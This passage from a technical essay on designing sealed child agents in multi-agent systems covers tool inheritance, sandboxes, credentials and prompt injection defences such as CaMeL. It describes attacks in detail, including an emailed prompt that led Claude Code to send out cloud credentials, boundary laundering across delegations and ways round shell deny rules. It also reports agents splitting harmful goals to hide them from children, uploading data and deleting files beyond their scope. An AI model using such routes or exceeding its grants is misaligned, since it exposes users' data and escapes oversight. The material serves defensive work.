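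A child that starts empty is therefore safer when people forget to update its definition. It is also easier to review, because the reviewer doesn't need to inspect the parent. In eve, though, the reviewer does have to know the framework's defaults.

It has two drawbacks. The child loses the parent's safeguards along with its capabilities, so if a root hook in eve performs a necessary check, the developer has to add that hook to the child too. Second, Sabic recommends copying a shared procedure into each child's skills folder, so a correction to one copy won't reach the others.

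An empty start also does not guarantee attenuation. An eve developer can give a child a tool that the root lacks, as a Claude Code user can by declaring a server in an agent file. Metis prevents this by intersecting the child's list with the parent's. A runtime could combine the two approaches by starting the child with nothing, adding the tools on an explicit list, and rejecting any that the parent lacks.

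### The case for copying the parent

The Java version of AgentScope, a framework for building agents, takes the opposite approach with its built-in general-purpose child, which the developer doesn't have to define. When the parent starts the child, AgentScope opens a new session in the parent's workspace and copies the parent's tools, hooks, execution settings and additional context files. The release-notes child can therefore deploy the software, although it cannot start children of its own.

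This saves a lot of setup. A developer may not know in advance whether a child will need the project's history, a test result or a customer record. If the child has all the parent's tools, it won't fail halfway through because she left one out. The child also keeps any checks she has attached as hooks. If the parent and child have the same authority and read the same material, an attacker who can mislead one can probably mislead the other, so restricting the child adds little protection.

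AgentScope gives no measurements of how many failures this avoids, but Zhang's comparison suggests that crude restrictions can block permitted work. A simple tool wrapper with no permission system completed 90.9% of the 33 tasks. A version that restricted whole categories of tools completed 72.7% and wrongly refused 15 of 24 permitted actions. Both versions allowed 20 unauthorised effects, so the added restrictions did not reduce that count. Both were deliberately simple comparison systems running scripted tasks, not competing products.

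The full version of Agent libOS completed every task, so tight limits don't have to cause failures. But its permissions suited tasks that the test had fully specified. Someone starting a child for an open-ended investigation doesn't have a full specification to base permissions on.

Copying the parent is reasonable when the child reads only trusted material and its mistakes are easy to undo. It is a poor choice when the parent delegates to keep untrusted text away from powerful tools, because the child then has those same tools while it reads the text.

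AgentScope also lets developers declare more limited child agents. The `tools` field in a declaration filters only the tools a child would inherit, so the child can still have tools that it registers itself. A reviewer has to check both the inherited tools and the ones the child registers.

### What each child receives

The table covers eve's declared children and AgentScope's general-purpose child. For the other systems, it describes an ordinary child.

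| Source | eve | OpenParallax | Metis | Agent libOS | AgentScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Its own files and the task message | The task description | Not specified, apart from the snapshot a fork gets | Its starting image and any skills it loads | The parent's context files and the task message |
| Tools | Its own and the framework's defaults | Groups the parent names | The parent's, after filtering | Its own table; each use needs permission | The parent's |
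| MCP servers and connectors | Its own connections | Groups the parent names; calls pass through Shield | Tools pass through the same filter and gate | Only servers the operator registers; each use needs permission | Any included in the parent's tools |
| Skills | Its own | Not specified | Can change instructions and visible tools; the gate still applies | Can change instructions and visible tools; grant no access to files, shell or servers | Not specified |
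| Hooks or equivalent checks | Its own hooks | The same Shield checks as the parent | A copied gate with the parent's rules | The runtime's permission checks | The parent's hooks |
| Conversation and memory | New | No access to the parent's | New, or a snapshot in a fork | Its own memory area; existing items need permission | A new conversation |
| Credentials | Its tools can use the application's keys | The child's process cannot read credential files directly | No separate credentials | The operator configures them; the model cannot choose them | Runs under the parent's user ID |
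| Files and host | Its own sandbox; developer-written tools run in the application | Its own process; the engine acts on the user's computer | The parent's host; a separate worktree is optional | The same host; file access needs permission | The parent's workspace |

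## What still gets in: the host, the task message and the returned result

Even if a developer has specified every tool, skill, server and hook that a child agent may use, the child still runs on a host computer, gets a task message from its parent, and sends a result back. Hostile text, or access the developer didn't list, can come in through any of these three routes.

### The host around the child

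A program normally starts with a copy of its launcher's environment variables, which are named settings. Developers often keep keys for cloud accounts and code hosts in these variables. A shell command that a child agent runs can use those keys, even though nobody listed them for the child.

*Secure agent setup* describes how Apache Magpie, an Apache project for maintaining repositories with agents, protects developers' machines. A wrapper starts Claude Code with a short list of environment variables and drops the rest, so a developer who needs a credential for one session has to name it. *RFC-AI-0002*, the project's formal proposal for this setup (Potiuk, 2026), lists the variables that remain. One gives the location of the program that holds the user's SSH keys, and a command that can reach that program can log in as the user without reading the keys.

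Magpie also turns on Claude Code's sandbox, which covers only shell commands. The agent's Read, Edit and Write tools run in the main program with the user's full file access. On Linux, a sandboxed command that tries to open the user's cloud credentials gets a file-not-found error, but the Read tool can open the same file unless a deny rule blocks it.

| Route | Does the shell sandbox limit it? | What else the user needs |
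|---|---|---|
| Files that shell commands open | Yes | Nothing more for commands inside the sandbox |
| Files that Read, Edit and Write open | No | Deny rules for those tools |
| Keys in environment variables | No | A wrapper that removes them before the agent starts |
| Commands the user has exempted from the sandbox | No | Approval for each action that changes something |
| Network connections from sandboxed commands | Yes, by address | Limits on what the allowed addresses accept |
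| MCP servers in the user's own configuration | No | Removal of servers the work doesn't need |

Deny rules for shell commands are weaker than deny rules for file tools. Apache Magpie calls them advisory because Claude Code compares a rule with the start of the command, so launching the same program a different way gets past it. Magpie therefore relies on the network filter to stop data from leaving.

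Its two documents conflict on whether that filter works on macOS. Potiuk lists unfiltered network traffic there as an open gap, while the setup guide describes a working filter on both macOS and Linux. A Mac user can test this by having a sandboxed command contact an address that isn't on the list.

A child also shares its parent's permission rules. Potiuk treats a whole session as one principal, a single party to which the rules apply. If a script accepts the caller's role as an argument, a read-only child can give its parent's role. Magpie solves this with two commands, a read-only one that runs without approval and one that can write and needs approval every time. The read-only command refuses any write before it looks at its configuration, so no argument or edited setting can make it write.

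Credentials are safer outside the agent's reach. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, recommend running the agent's core program in a sandbox and keeping both the credentials and the policy engine outside it. gVisor, the sandboxing software they describe, makes it harder for a program to attack the host's kernel. They call gVisor "necessary, but not sufficient" because somebody still has to decide what the sandboxed agent may do.

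A separate process can also add the credential to each request as it leaves. The agent still writes the request, though, so it could send the credential to an attacker's server, as McKerchar points out in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos. He prefers a process that holds the credential and makes the call in a fixed form, so the agent chooses only the operation and its parameters. The developer then has to define every integration in advance.

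Stronger isolation also makes agents harder for security teams to monitor. Anthropic found that Cowork's virtual machine kept companies' endpoint security software from monitoring what the agent did. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but they can't watch the agent live.

### An allowed address is a grant of authority

In their demonstration, Perot and Chen had OpenClaw, running inside gVisor, take a screenshot of a public website. OpenClaw's web interface couldn't display the image, so the agent uploaded it to a public image host and replied with the link. The upload was an accident rather than the result of an attack, and the image was harmless. But the sandbox had no rule against such uploads, and doing the same with a private document would have leaked it.

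A list of allowed addresses would have stopped that upload, but such a list can also permit too much. Cowork's list had to include Anthropic's own service, because Cowork can't work without it, and Cowork's agent uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account there.

Anthropic concluded that allowing an address grants authority over every function anyone can reach there. The proxy that now rejects other keys had to run inside the virtual machine, because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request with the attacker's key from an ordinary request by that key's owner. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make the server fetch data itself.

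An entry in a sealed set should therefore specify the operations and the account as well as the address. Magpie's list falls short. It includes GitHub and Google addresses that accept uploads, and according to its documentation, the filter doesn't block a command that sends data to them.

McKerchar warns that strict lists conflict with useful work, since a research agent can't know in advance which sites it will need. This is less of a problem for a child agent with one job. A child that drafts release notes, for example, may need no network access at all.

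### Instructions that arrive as the task

Anthropic's February 2026 exercise is the clearest evidence that a fixed tool list isn't enough. An email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague contained a prompt that read like routine setup instructions. The prompt led Claude Code to send out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All 25 runs used the same well-written prompt, so the rate doesn't measure how often deceptive prompts succeed in general.

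Anthropic's model-level defences look for actions that don't fit what the user wants, so they had nothing unusual to detect when the instruction came from the user. Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have followed the same script.

The attack needed only one file and one outgoing request. A child whose tool list includes the shell could read the file and send the request without using any unlisted tool. To stop the attack, the sealed set has to limit which files the child can read or where it can send data, preferably both.

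A child is in much the same position as that employee's agent whenever it receives a task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the parent's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside a child, so every task looks fully authorised. If the parent has read hostile text and copied it into the task, the child receives that text with the authority of a user.

A fresh context can make a parent's deception harder to notice. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) reports tests in which children saw only what the parent wrote for them. Parents with a harmful goal tended to split it into narrow instructions instead of passing it on, so each child received a harmless-looking piece and could not compare it with the full goal.

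Hostile text can also reach a parent through people investigating it. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in an internal Slack discussion. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode checks a task before the child starts. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. It can therefore compare the task with the user's request and refuse the delegation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode is the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, so many users now have the check without configuring it.

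The classifier still misses a significant share of harmful actions. Anthropic reports these results for the full system:

| Test | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions from employees' real sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The 17% comes from a small sample, with about nine missed actions, and Anthropic gives no separate rate for delegation. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. That weakness probably matters for contaminated tasks, which are likely to resemble the user's request because the parent writes them while working on it.

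### What the child sends back

A child can protect its parent by reading untrusted material and returning only facts. But Anthropic warns that if the parent trusts the child's report more than a raw tool result because the report came from the user's own system, the child has made the attacker's text more persuasive.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) sketches a meeting-scheduling assistant in which a quarantined agent reads the email thread and passes suggested times to a privileged agent that can edit the calendar. Suppose the privileged agent is the parent and can also send mail, and an attacker has added a line to the thread to try to obtain the project's files.

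In a free-text report, the child gives a time and adds that the supplier needs the project files sent to a new address before the meeting. The parent reads the request in its own child's words, with no sign that it came from a stranger. The parent has a mail tool and access to the files, so it may send them.

With fixed fields, the program accepts only these values:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
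| Start time | One of 320 half-hour slots over the next 20 working days |
| Length | 30 or 60 minutes |
| Status | Proposed, confirmed or declined |

There are 320 × 2 × 3 = 1,920 possible reports, and none can contain a sentence, a file name or an address. The program has to reject anything else. Telling the child to use the fields isn't enough, because the attacker's text may have influenced the child.

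The attacker can still choose among the 1,920 reports. A false "declined" could lead the parent to cancel a meeting, and a false time could displace another appointment. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes injected data from injected instructions because an agent that correctly follows its own instructions can still do harm if its facts are false. The parent should therefore confirm a cancellation with the user or check it against another source.

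A single loosely defined field can undo the protection. A "notes" field lets the attacker's sentence through again. An email address field accepts the attacker's address as well as the supplier's, unless the program checks the address against a list from outside the thread.

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design. Worker agents handle the tool calls, and ordinary code checks each result against a schema before the main agent receives it. With this isolation alone, 2.19% of attacks succeeded. With further checks on commands and a step that removes suspicious text, the rate was 0.78% on the prompt injection benchmark AgentDojo and 4.25% on another benchmark, ASB.

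The design didn't make the agent less useful. The agent completed 64.36% of ordinary tasks with it and 63.54% with no defense, a difference too small to count as an improvement.

Wen and colleagues also show why raw text should stay out of the parent. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, an attack that arrived with the first result succeeded 60.53% of the time, compared with 15.38% for the second and 5.88% for the third. They attribute this to the model processing the text again at every later step. The pattern is less clear in tasks with three calls, where the rates were 40.26% for the first result and 35% for the second.

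Claude Code's auto mode also checks a child's actions before its report goes back. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning, but the parent still receives the report. In the meeting example, the child has only read an email and written a summary, so this check may find nothing wrong.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Willison proposed a more thorough separation in 2023, the dual-model pattern. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL, which researchers published in 2025, turns this into a working system. If the user asks for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague called Julie, it works as follows:

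1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program that queries the database, has the text summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, stores the query's result in a variable that the privileged model doesn't read.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary.
4. The interpreter, which has tracked where the summary came from, checks the security policy and sends the message.

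An instruction in an applicant's record can't add a step, because the program already exists when the quarantined model reads the record, but it can still corrupt data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an altered recipient address, which the policy check is meant to catch.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) tested whether this protection survives delegation. They split the applicant task among a parent and two children, one to query the database and one to send messages, with each agent running CaMeL. The parent put the summary into the messaging child's task message, and that child's privileged model treated it as a request from its user. An instruction hidden in the database then made the messaging child email the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering. The attack did not change the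 programs of the parent or the database child.

They also show that the problem is general. An agent has control-flow integrity if its tool calls stay within a plan that only trusted information has determined. Let agent Aᵢ have a tool T that returns untrusted data, and suppose the system has at least two agents. There are two cases:

- If Aᵢ has a child, some request will make Aᵢ call T and put the result into the child's instructions.
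- If Aᵢ has a parent, some request will make the parent call Aᵢ, receive T's result, and call Aᵢ again with instructions that include it.

Either way, untrusted data helps determine an agent's plan, so the whole system lacks control-flow integrity even if every agent has it. The proof assumes that agents can freely pass one tool's output to another, and it shows only that at least one request is unsafe.

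The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each delegation into two parts. The `message` contains instructions that the child's privileged model reads, and `variables` contains data that the model can pass to tools but cannot read. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and it preserves the record of each value's source when the value moves between agents.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration, using a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

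| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. Most of the average improvement comes from two older models, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help. The researchers caution that attacks that adapt to the model could succeed more often, and cite a public competition in which every frontier model failed at least sometimes. The case for CaMeL therefore depends more on its guarantee against untested attacks than on the measured improvement.

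On 112 multi-step industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL, which also protects delegation, lowered it by only another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model has to plan before it sees any data. A CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step after an unexpected result. In some runs, a child couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, which the parent's program then used. The privileged model also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, which many tools don't provide.

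Untrusted data has some influence even in multi-CaMeL. If the program has one branch for an urgent record and another for a routine one, an attacker who controls the record can choose the branch. The interpreter also misses some indirect dependencies, so it can treat a value as trusted even when untrusted data determined it. The experiments ran without security policies, so they don't show how well policies would stop false or private data from moving through a permitted step.

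Few users can choose this protection yet. McKerchar wrote in 2026 that no mainstream agent program had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. His examples were Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI. He advises companies to assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and to limit what the model can reach.

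## Building a sealed child agent, step by step

An agent program can build a sealed set for a child in eight steps:

```text
seal(task, parent, policy):
1  sources = every tool, text, program and login that could reach the child
2  allowed = task.requests ∩ parent.holds ∩ policy.permits
3  for each item in allowed:
       save a copy of its exact content and record the digest
       stop if the digest differs from the one that policy approved
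4  add the hooks that policy requires, with their digests
       manifest = allowed + hooks, now fixed
5  tokens = new credentials for this manifest only, with an early expiry
6  start the child from the saved copies, with automatic discovery off
       stop if a test of any restriction fails
7  for each call: run it only if the manifest permits the tool and its arguments
8  when the child ends: revoke the tokens and stop whatever it started
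```

None of the agent programs described so far performs all eight steps, as far as their documentation shows.

Step 2 discards most of what step 1 finds, but step 1 is still necessary because the program can't switch off a source that nobody listed. Hooks and environment variables, for example, reach a child without appearing in any request.

In step 2, a missing list counts as empty. Metis instead treats a missing list as no restriction, so forgetting one there gives the child more access. Where an item has limits, such as folders or repositories, the child gets only what all three lists allow.

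The check in step 7 would be useful even without attackers. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests agents on harmless tasks that they could finish within the authorised scope. In one example, three of the four products deleted an old settings file anyway.

The danger in a tool call is often in its arguments, so checking tool names alone isn't enough. Each policy in *AgentCap* (2026) marks which returned fields are untrusted and which arguments are security-sensitive. The researchers wrote the policies from the tool schemas and task descriptions, then froze the policies before the test runs.

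### An invented example

A developer's parent agent has 6 MCP servers, 90 tools, 12 skills, 3 plugins and 5 hooks. Fourteen libraries that her project depends on have new versions, and she wants to know which updates could break something. The parent delegates this to a child, which has to read release notes written by strangers. The parent's model requests five items:

- `get_release`, which fetches one release's notes from the code host
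- `create_issue`, which opens a ticket there
- `lookup_advisory`, which searches a vulnerability database
- Read, for the project's files
- `dependency-summary`, a skill that describes how to write the summary

The parent has no connection to the vulnerability database, so the child doesn't get `lookup_advisory`. It doesn't get `create_issue` either, because company policy forbids giving write tools to any child that reads text from outsiders.

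The developer can also test whether the child needs everything that is left. *Aletheia* (2026) describes how to do this for rule files in code repositories by removing one permission, running the task again and checking whether it still succeeds. Here the task message already names each library with its old and new versions, so the child finishes without Read, and she deletes it. One successful run doesn't prove that the child can always do without Read, because the model may approach the task differently next time. The test is most useful for a child that a team starts often.

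The skill comes from a plugin that also contains a hook and a server. The program copies out the skill's text and leaves the rest behind. The finished manifest looks like this, in a made-up format with shortened digests:

```yaml
child: dependency-summary-01
task: sha256:19ac…            # names 14 libraries and their versions
instructions:
  - skill: dependency-summary
    content: sha256:7b20…
tools:
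  - name: codehost.get_release
    definition: sha256:c94f…
    repositories: the 14 named in the task
    max_calls: 60
hooks:
  - log-every-call: sha256:0d3e…
  - block-secrets: sha256:a871…
credentials:
  - service: codehost
    rights: read releases of public repositories
    expires: 30 minutes
    held_by: gateway
instruction_files: none
memory: none
environment_variables: none
plugins: none
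child_agents: none
resume: no
output: 14 entries, shown to the user
```

The manifest must include every line, even where the value is `none`, so that deleting one causes an error instead of restoring a default. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that builds each agent's environment from a similar manifest, which also covers the model version, request rates and the points where a person must confirm an action. If an agent's manifest doesn't declare network access, its environment contains no code for making network calls.

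The gateway in the manifest is a separate program that holds the token and adds it to permitted requests. AgenticOS ties each token to one agent, one manifest, one chain of requests and a budget, so another task can't reuse it.

The last line keeps text written by strangers out of the parent's context. The program shows the entries to the user and tells the parent's model only that the child has finished. If the parent has to act on the result, it should get fixed fields instead. Claude Code returns the child's whole report to the parent, under a header stating that instructions inside it carry no authority from the user. According to Anthropic, it also scans the report for text that imitates its own system messages, but the scan doesn't check whether the content is malicious.

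### Counting what outsiders can change

For this count, an outsider is anyone outside the company except the makers of the agent program and the model. The agent program provides 14 of the 90 tools, and the servers provide the other 76. Eight skills and two hooks come from plugins. The developer and her colleagues wrote the other four skills and three hooks.

| Kind of item | Parent has | Outsiders can change | Child has | Outsiders can still change |
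|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Tools | 90 | 76 | 1 | 0 |
| Skills | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Plugins | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hooks | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 116 | 95 | 5 | 1 |

Outsiders wrote the child's skill and its tool definition, but the digests stop later changes from taking effect. The remaining item is the code host's server.

The figure of 95 overstates the number of possible attackers, since one publisher can change several skills at once. At least nine outside parties control those items, six through the servers and three through the plugins. For the child, the number of outside parties falls to one. The libraries' authors can still write anything in their release notes, and no list can prevent that, because the child's task is to read them.

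### Parents ask for too much

The example assumes a fairly restrained parent. In *ClawArena-Team*, Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models as parents that had to create children and choose the children's tools and files. With every parent model, the children opened on average fewer than half of the files they received. The highest share was 49.2%, with Claude Fable 5 as the parent. The parents chose tools better. For every model except the weakest, children used 67% to 80% of the tool types they received.

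The file measure is a little harsh, because a parent can't always know which of several files holds the answer. But a parent's request alone is clearly not a safe manifest.

Training can improve the requests. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) uses the step-by-step procedures in skills to work out which tools and files each delegated step needs, and trains models on delegations built that way. For one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the share of granted files that children used rose from 35.4% to 59.5%, and the share of granted tools they used rose from 59.9% to 73.3%.

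A parent could use the same idea without training by taking the request from the skill that describes the job. But a hostile skill could contain a long list of requirements, so the parent's own limits and the company's policy must still apply.

### Five tests

These checks are hypothetical, since the example is invented. The program can drop anything that isn't on the list, because the child never needed it. If something on the list is missing or different, the program has to stop, because the child would otherwise run without an instruction or limit that somebody relied on.

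| What happens | Step that catches it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The user connects a seventh server while the child is running | 6 (discovery is off), then 7 if the child calls it anyway | Drop the server; the child carries on |
| The plugin's publisher changes the skill before the start | 3 (digest check) | Stop; don't start the child |
| Someone types `repositorys` in the manifest | 6 (test of restrictions) | Stop; don't start the child |
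| The parent sends the finished child a new message | 8 (the child has ended and its token no longer works) | Refuse; seal a new child if the work is needed |
| The child tries to start a child of its own | 7 (call check) | Refuse the call; the child carries on |

The server test works only if the manifest names each tool exactly instead of admitting everything a server offers.

If the publisher changes the skill after the child has started, the child isn't affected because it reads the saved copy. Before the child starts, the program has to record digests and also compare them, a check that was missing in Plugin4Shell.

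The misspelled restriction is the most dangerous of the five, because the child appears to work. If the program ignored the unknown field, as Claude Code does in its own agent files, the child could read releases from any public repository. A program that rejects unknown fields would catch the typo, but it could still fail to enforce a correctly spelled restriction.

Testing each restriction catches both. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Permission Denied*, where they test coding agents under security policies. They probe every restriction before each run and start the run only if all are active. In the example, the probe would request a release from a fifteenth repository, which should be refused.

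#### Resumed children

Suppose the developer asks about one more library two days later, and the parent sends a message to the old child. According to Anthropic, a resumed child in Claude Code keeps its whole conversation and the tools it had when it first ran. Claude Code keeps these conversations for 30 days by default.

Resuming a sealed child should count as a new start, with all eight steps. The old conversation contains 14 strangers' release notes, so it should be treated as one more source and stay out unless it is requested for the task and policy permits it. Restoring the old tools can also break attenuation, because the child may get back a tool that the parent has since lost.

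Cai and colleagues' model includes both one-time and persistent children. A sealed child should be one-time by default. A persistent child, such as one that watches for new releases, needs a date on which the program ends it and seals a replacement.

#### Grandchildren

If policy allows nesting, the program repeats the procedure with the child as the parent. Let S₀, S₁ and S₂ be the authority held by the parent, child and grandchild. Each intersection can only remove items, so S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀, and the same holds at any depth. These sets exclude the hooks that policy adds in step 4, because those come from the administrators.

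The program has to deduct the grandchildren's calls from the child's call budget. Otherwise, a child limited to 60 calls could start three agents with 60 calls each, and the four could make 240 between them. The grandchildren's tokens should expire no later than the child's, and ending the child should also end the grandchildren.

A child with command-line access could start another agent program without calling the delegation tool, so the operating system has to enforce the limits. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, every process an agent starts inherits the agent's restrictions.

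### What a digest can't fix

The digest of `get_release` will no longer match if someone rewrites the tool's description. But the program can't compute a digest of the software on the code host's computers, or of replies the host hasn't sent yet. The host could return different notes for the same release tomorrow, and every digest would still match. The child's model has the same weakness if a company serves it over the network, because the manifest can name a version but the program can't check that the company is running that version.

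A better arrangement is possible here because the task message names every release. Ordinary code can fetch the 14 sets of notes before the child starts, save them and record their digests. The child then doesn't need a server or a token. Outsiders can't change any of its items, although any hostile sentence already in the notes when the code fetched them will remain. The saved files also show exactly what the child read, which helps if something goes wrong.

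Fetching in advance works only when somebody knows what the child will need to read. If the child must query a service while it runs, the manifest can fix the address, the account and the permitted operations, and the gateway can reject replies of the wrong size or format. The program can also record a digest of each reply, but that only helps an investigator afterwards.

### When the child needs something more

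Suppose 13 libraries have full release notes and the fourteenth only links to a migration guide on its website. The child can't finish without that page.

In the system that *Beyond OAuth* (2026) tests, a blocked call opens a permission dialog with the user. This is quick, and it seems reasonable when the agent has read only trusted material. Here, the child that wants the page has already read 14 strangers' text, and one of them suggested the link. If the user says yes, the same child gets web access with all that text still in its context. It is safer to end the child and start another:

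1. The child returns its 13 finished entries and a request with fixed fields: the kind of item, the address and the library's name.
2. The program ends the child and revokes its token.
3. The program checks the request against what the parent holds and what policy permits. A person then approves it, unless policy already allows that documentation site.
4. The program seals a second child, which can fetch that one page and nothing else.

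The second child doesn't need the code host's token, so neither child has both kinds of access. An address can also leak data, but the first child had nothing secret to put in it. However, the second child has to start afresh, so anything the first worked out but didn't write down is lost.

Children don't always ask. Davidovich and colleagues found that most of the additional failures under strict limits were runs that ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer, not runs that stopped early. The program therefore has to decide when to end a child that keeps trying. Ending it at the first refused call would be too strict, because children in Xiong and colleagues' tests attempted forbidden access between 0.48 and 5.78 times each on average, depending on the parent model (excluding the weakest). Three refusals for the same item might be a sensible limit, but that number is a guess.

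A precise task message also prevents some requests. The benchmark in *Beyond OAuth* pairs vague tasks, which use phrases such as "necessary channels", with versions that name the channels. It tests whether the system blocks calls made for the vague version and permits them for the precise one. Naming the 14 libraries in the example serves the same purpose as naming the channels.

### What restriction costs

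The clearest figures for failed tasks come from agents in locked-down environments, not from delegation. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 coding agents on 89 terminal tasks, three times each. They compared full administrator rights and open network access with a strict policy that allowed only a short list of network addresses, a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. Under the strict policy, success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

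These losses are probably larger than those a well-chosen manifest would cause, because a manifest written for a task would leave that task possible. The strict policy makes seven of the tasks impossible, which could account for up to 7.9 points of any agent's loss.

Much of the remaining loss seems to come from the missing administrator rights, which a child that summarises text does not need. The table shows the two agents the researchers examined more closely.

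| Agent | Full rights | Without administrator rights | Full strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |

The agents in this study also discovered the limits only when something failed. A parent can describe a child's limits in the task message, which should avoid some wasted attempts, but the study didn't test that.

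Studies of delegation itself show little sign that generous grants help. Xiong and colleagues report that parent agents that granted too much didn't complete more tasks as a result. In *From Procedures to Permissions*, training raised the larger model's task completion from 45.0% to 56.6% and made its grants tighter. The tighter grants may not have caused the improvement, because the training also taught the model how to do the tasks. Training on another set of delegation data made the grants looser and raised completion slightly, to 48.1%.

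Delegation is expensive even before the child is sealed. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with parents whose children had restricted tool lists suited to their roles. It scores cost as s / (s + d), where s is the single agent's cost and d is the cost with delegation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 33.1% with specialised children, so delegation cost about twice as much as using a single agent on the delegated tasks the model completed. Its success rate on delegated tasks was almost the same as the single agent's.

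Some of that expense is avoidable. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated in 93.5% of the tasks that didn't need delegation. Each unnecessary child agent would also need its own manifest, so a team that seals its child agents has another reason to start fewer.

None of these studies ran the same child agents twice, once sealed and once with everything the parent has, so the number of tasks that fail because of sealing is unknown. Zhang's tests of Agent libOS come closest. Tight limits caused no failures in those tests, but Zhang specified every permitted action in advance.

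These studies also don't measure how long people take to write and review a manifest. In the example, a reviewer checks 5 items instead of 116, but somebody first has to write the policy and approve the skill's digest. That effort is worthwhile for a child that a team starts every week. For a one-time job, it may be easier for the parent's program to fetch the text and start a child with no tools.

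There is no figure for stale instructions either. A sealed child misses any correction the user makes after it starts, which matters little over 30 minutes but a good deal over several days. Leaving a child open to updates doesn't guarantee they will have any effect. Xiong and colleagues describe a case in which the parent acknowledged a correction in conversation but never put it into the finished document.

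An approved skill can gradually become outdated if nobody reviews it again. A team can give each approved digest an expiry date, after which step 3 rejects the item. If the team then misses a review, the child stops, which people will notice, instead of continuing to work from old instructions.
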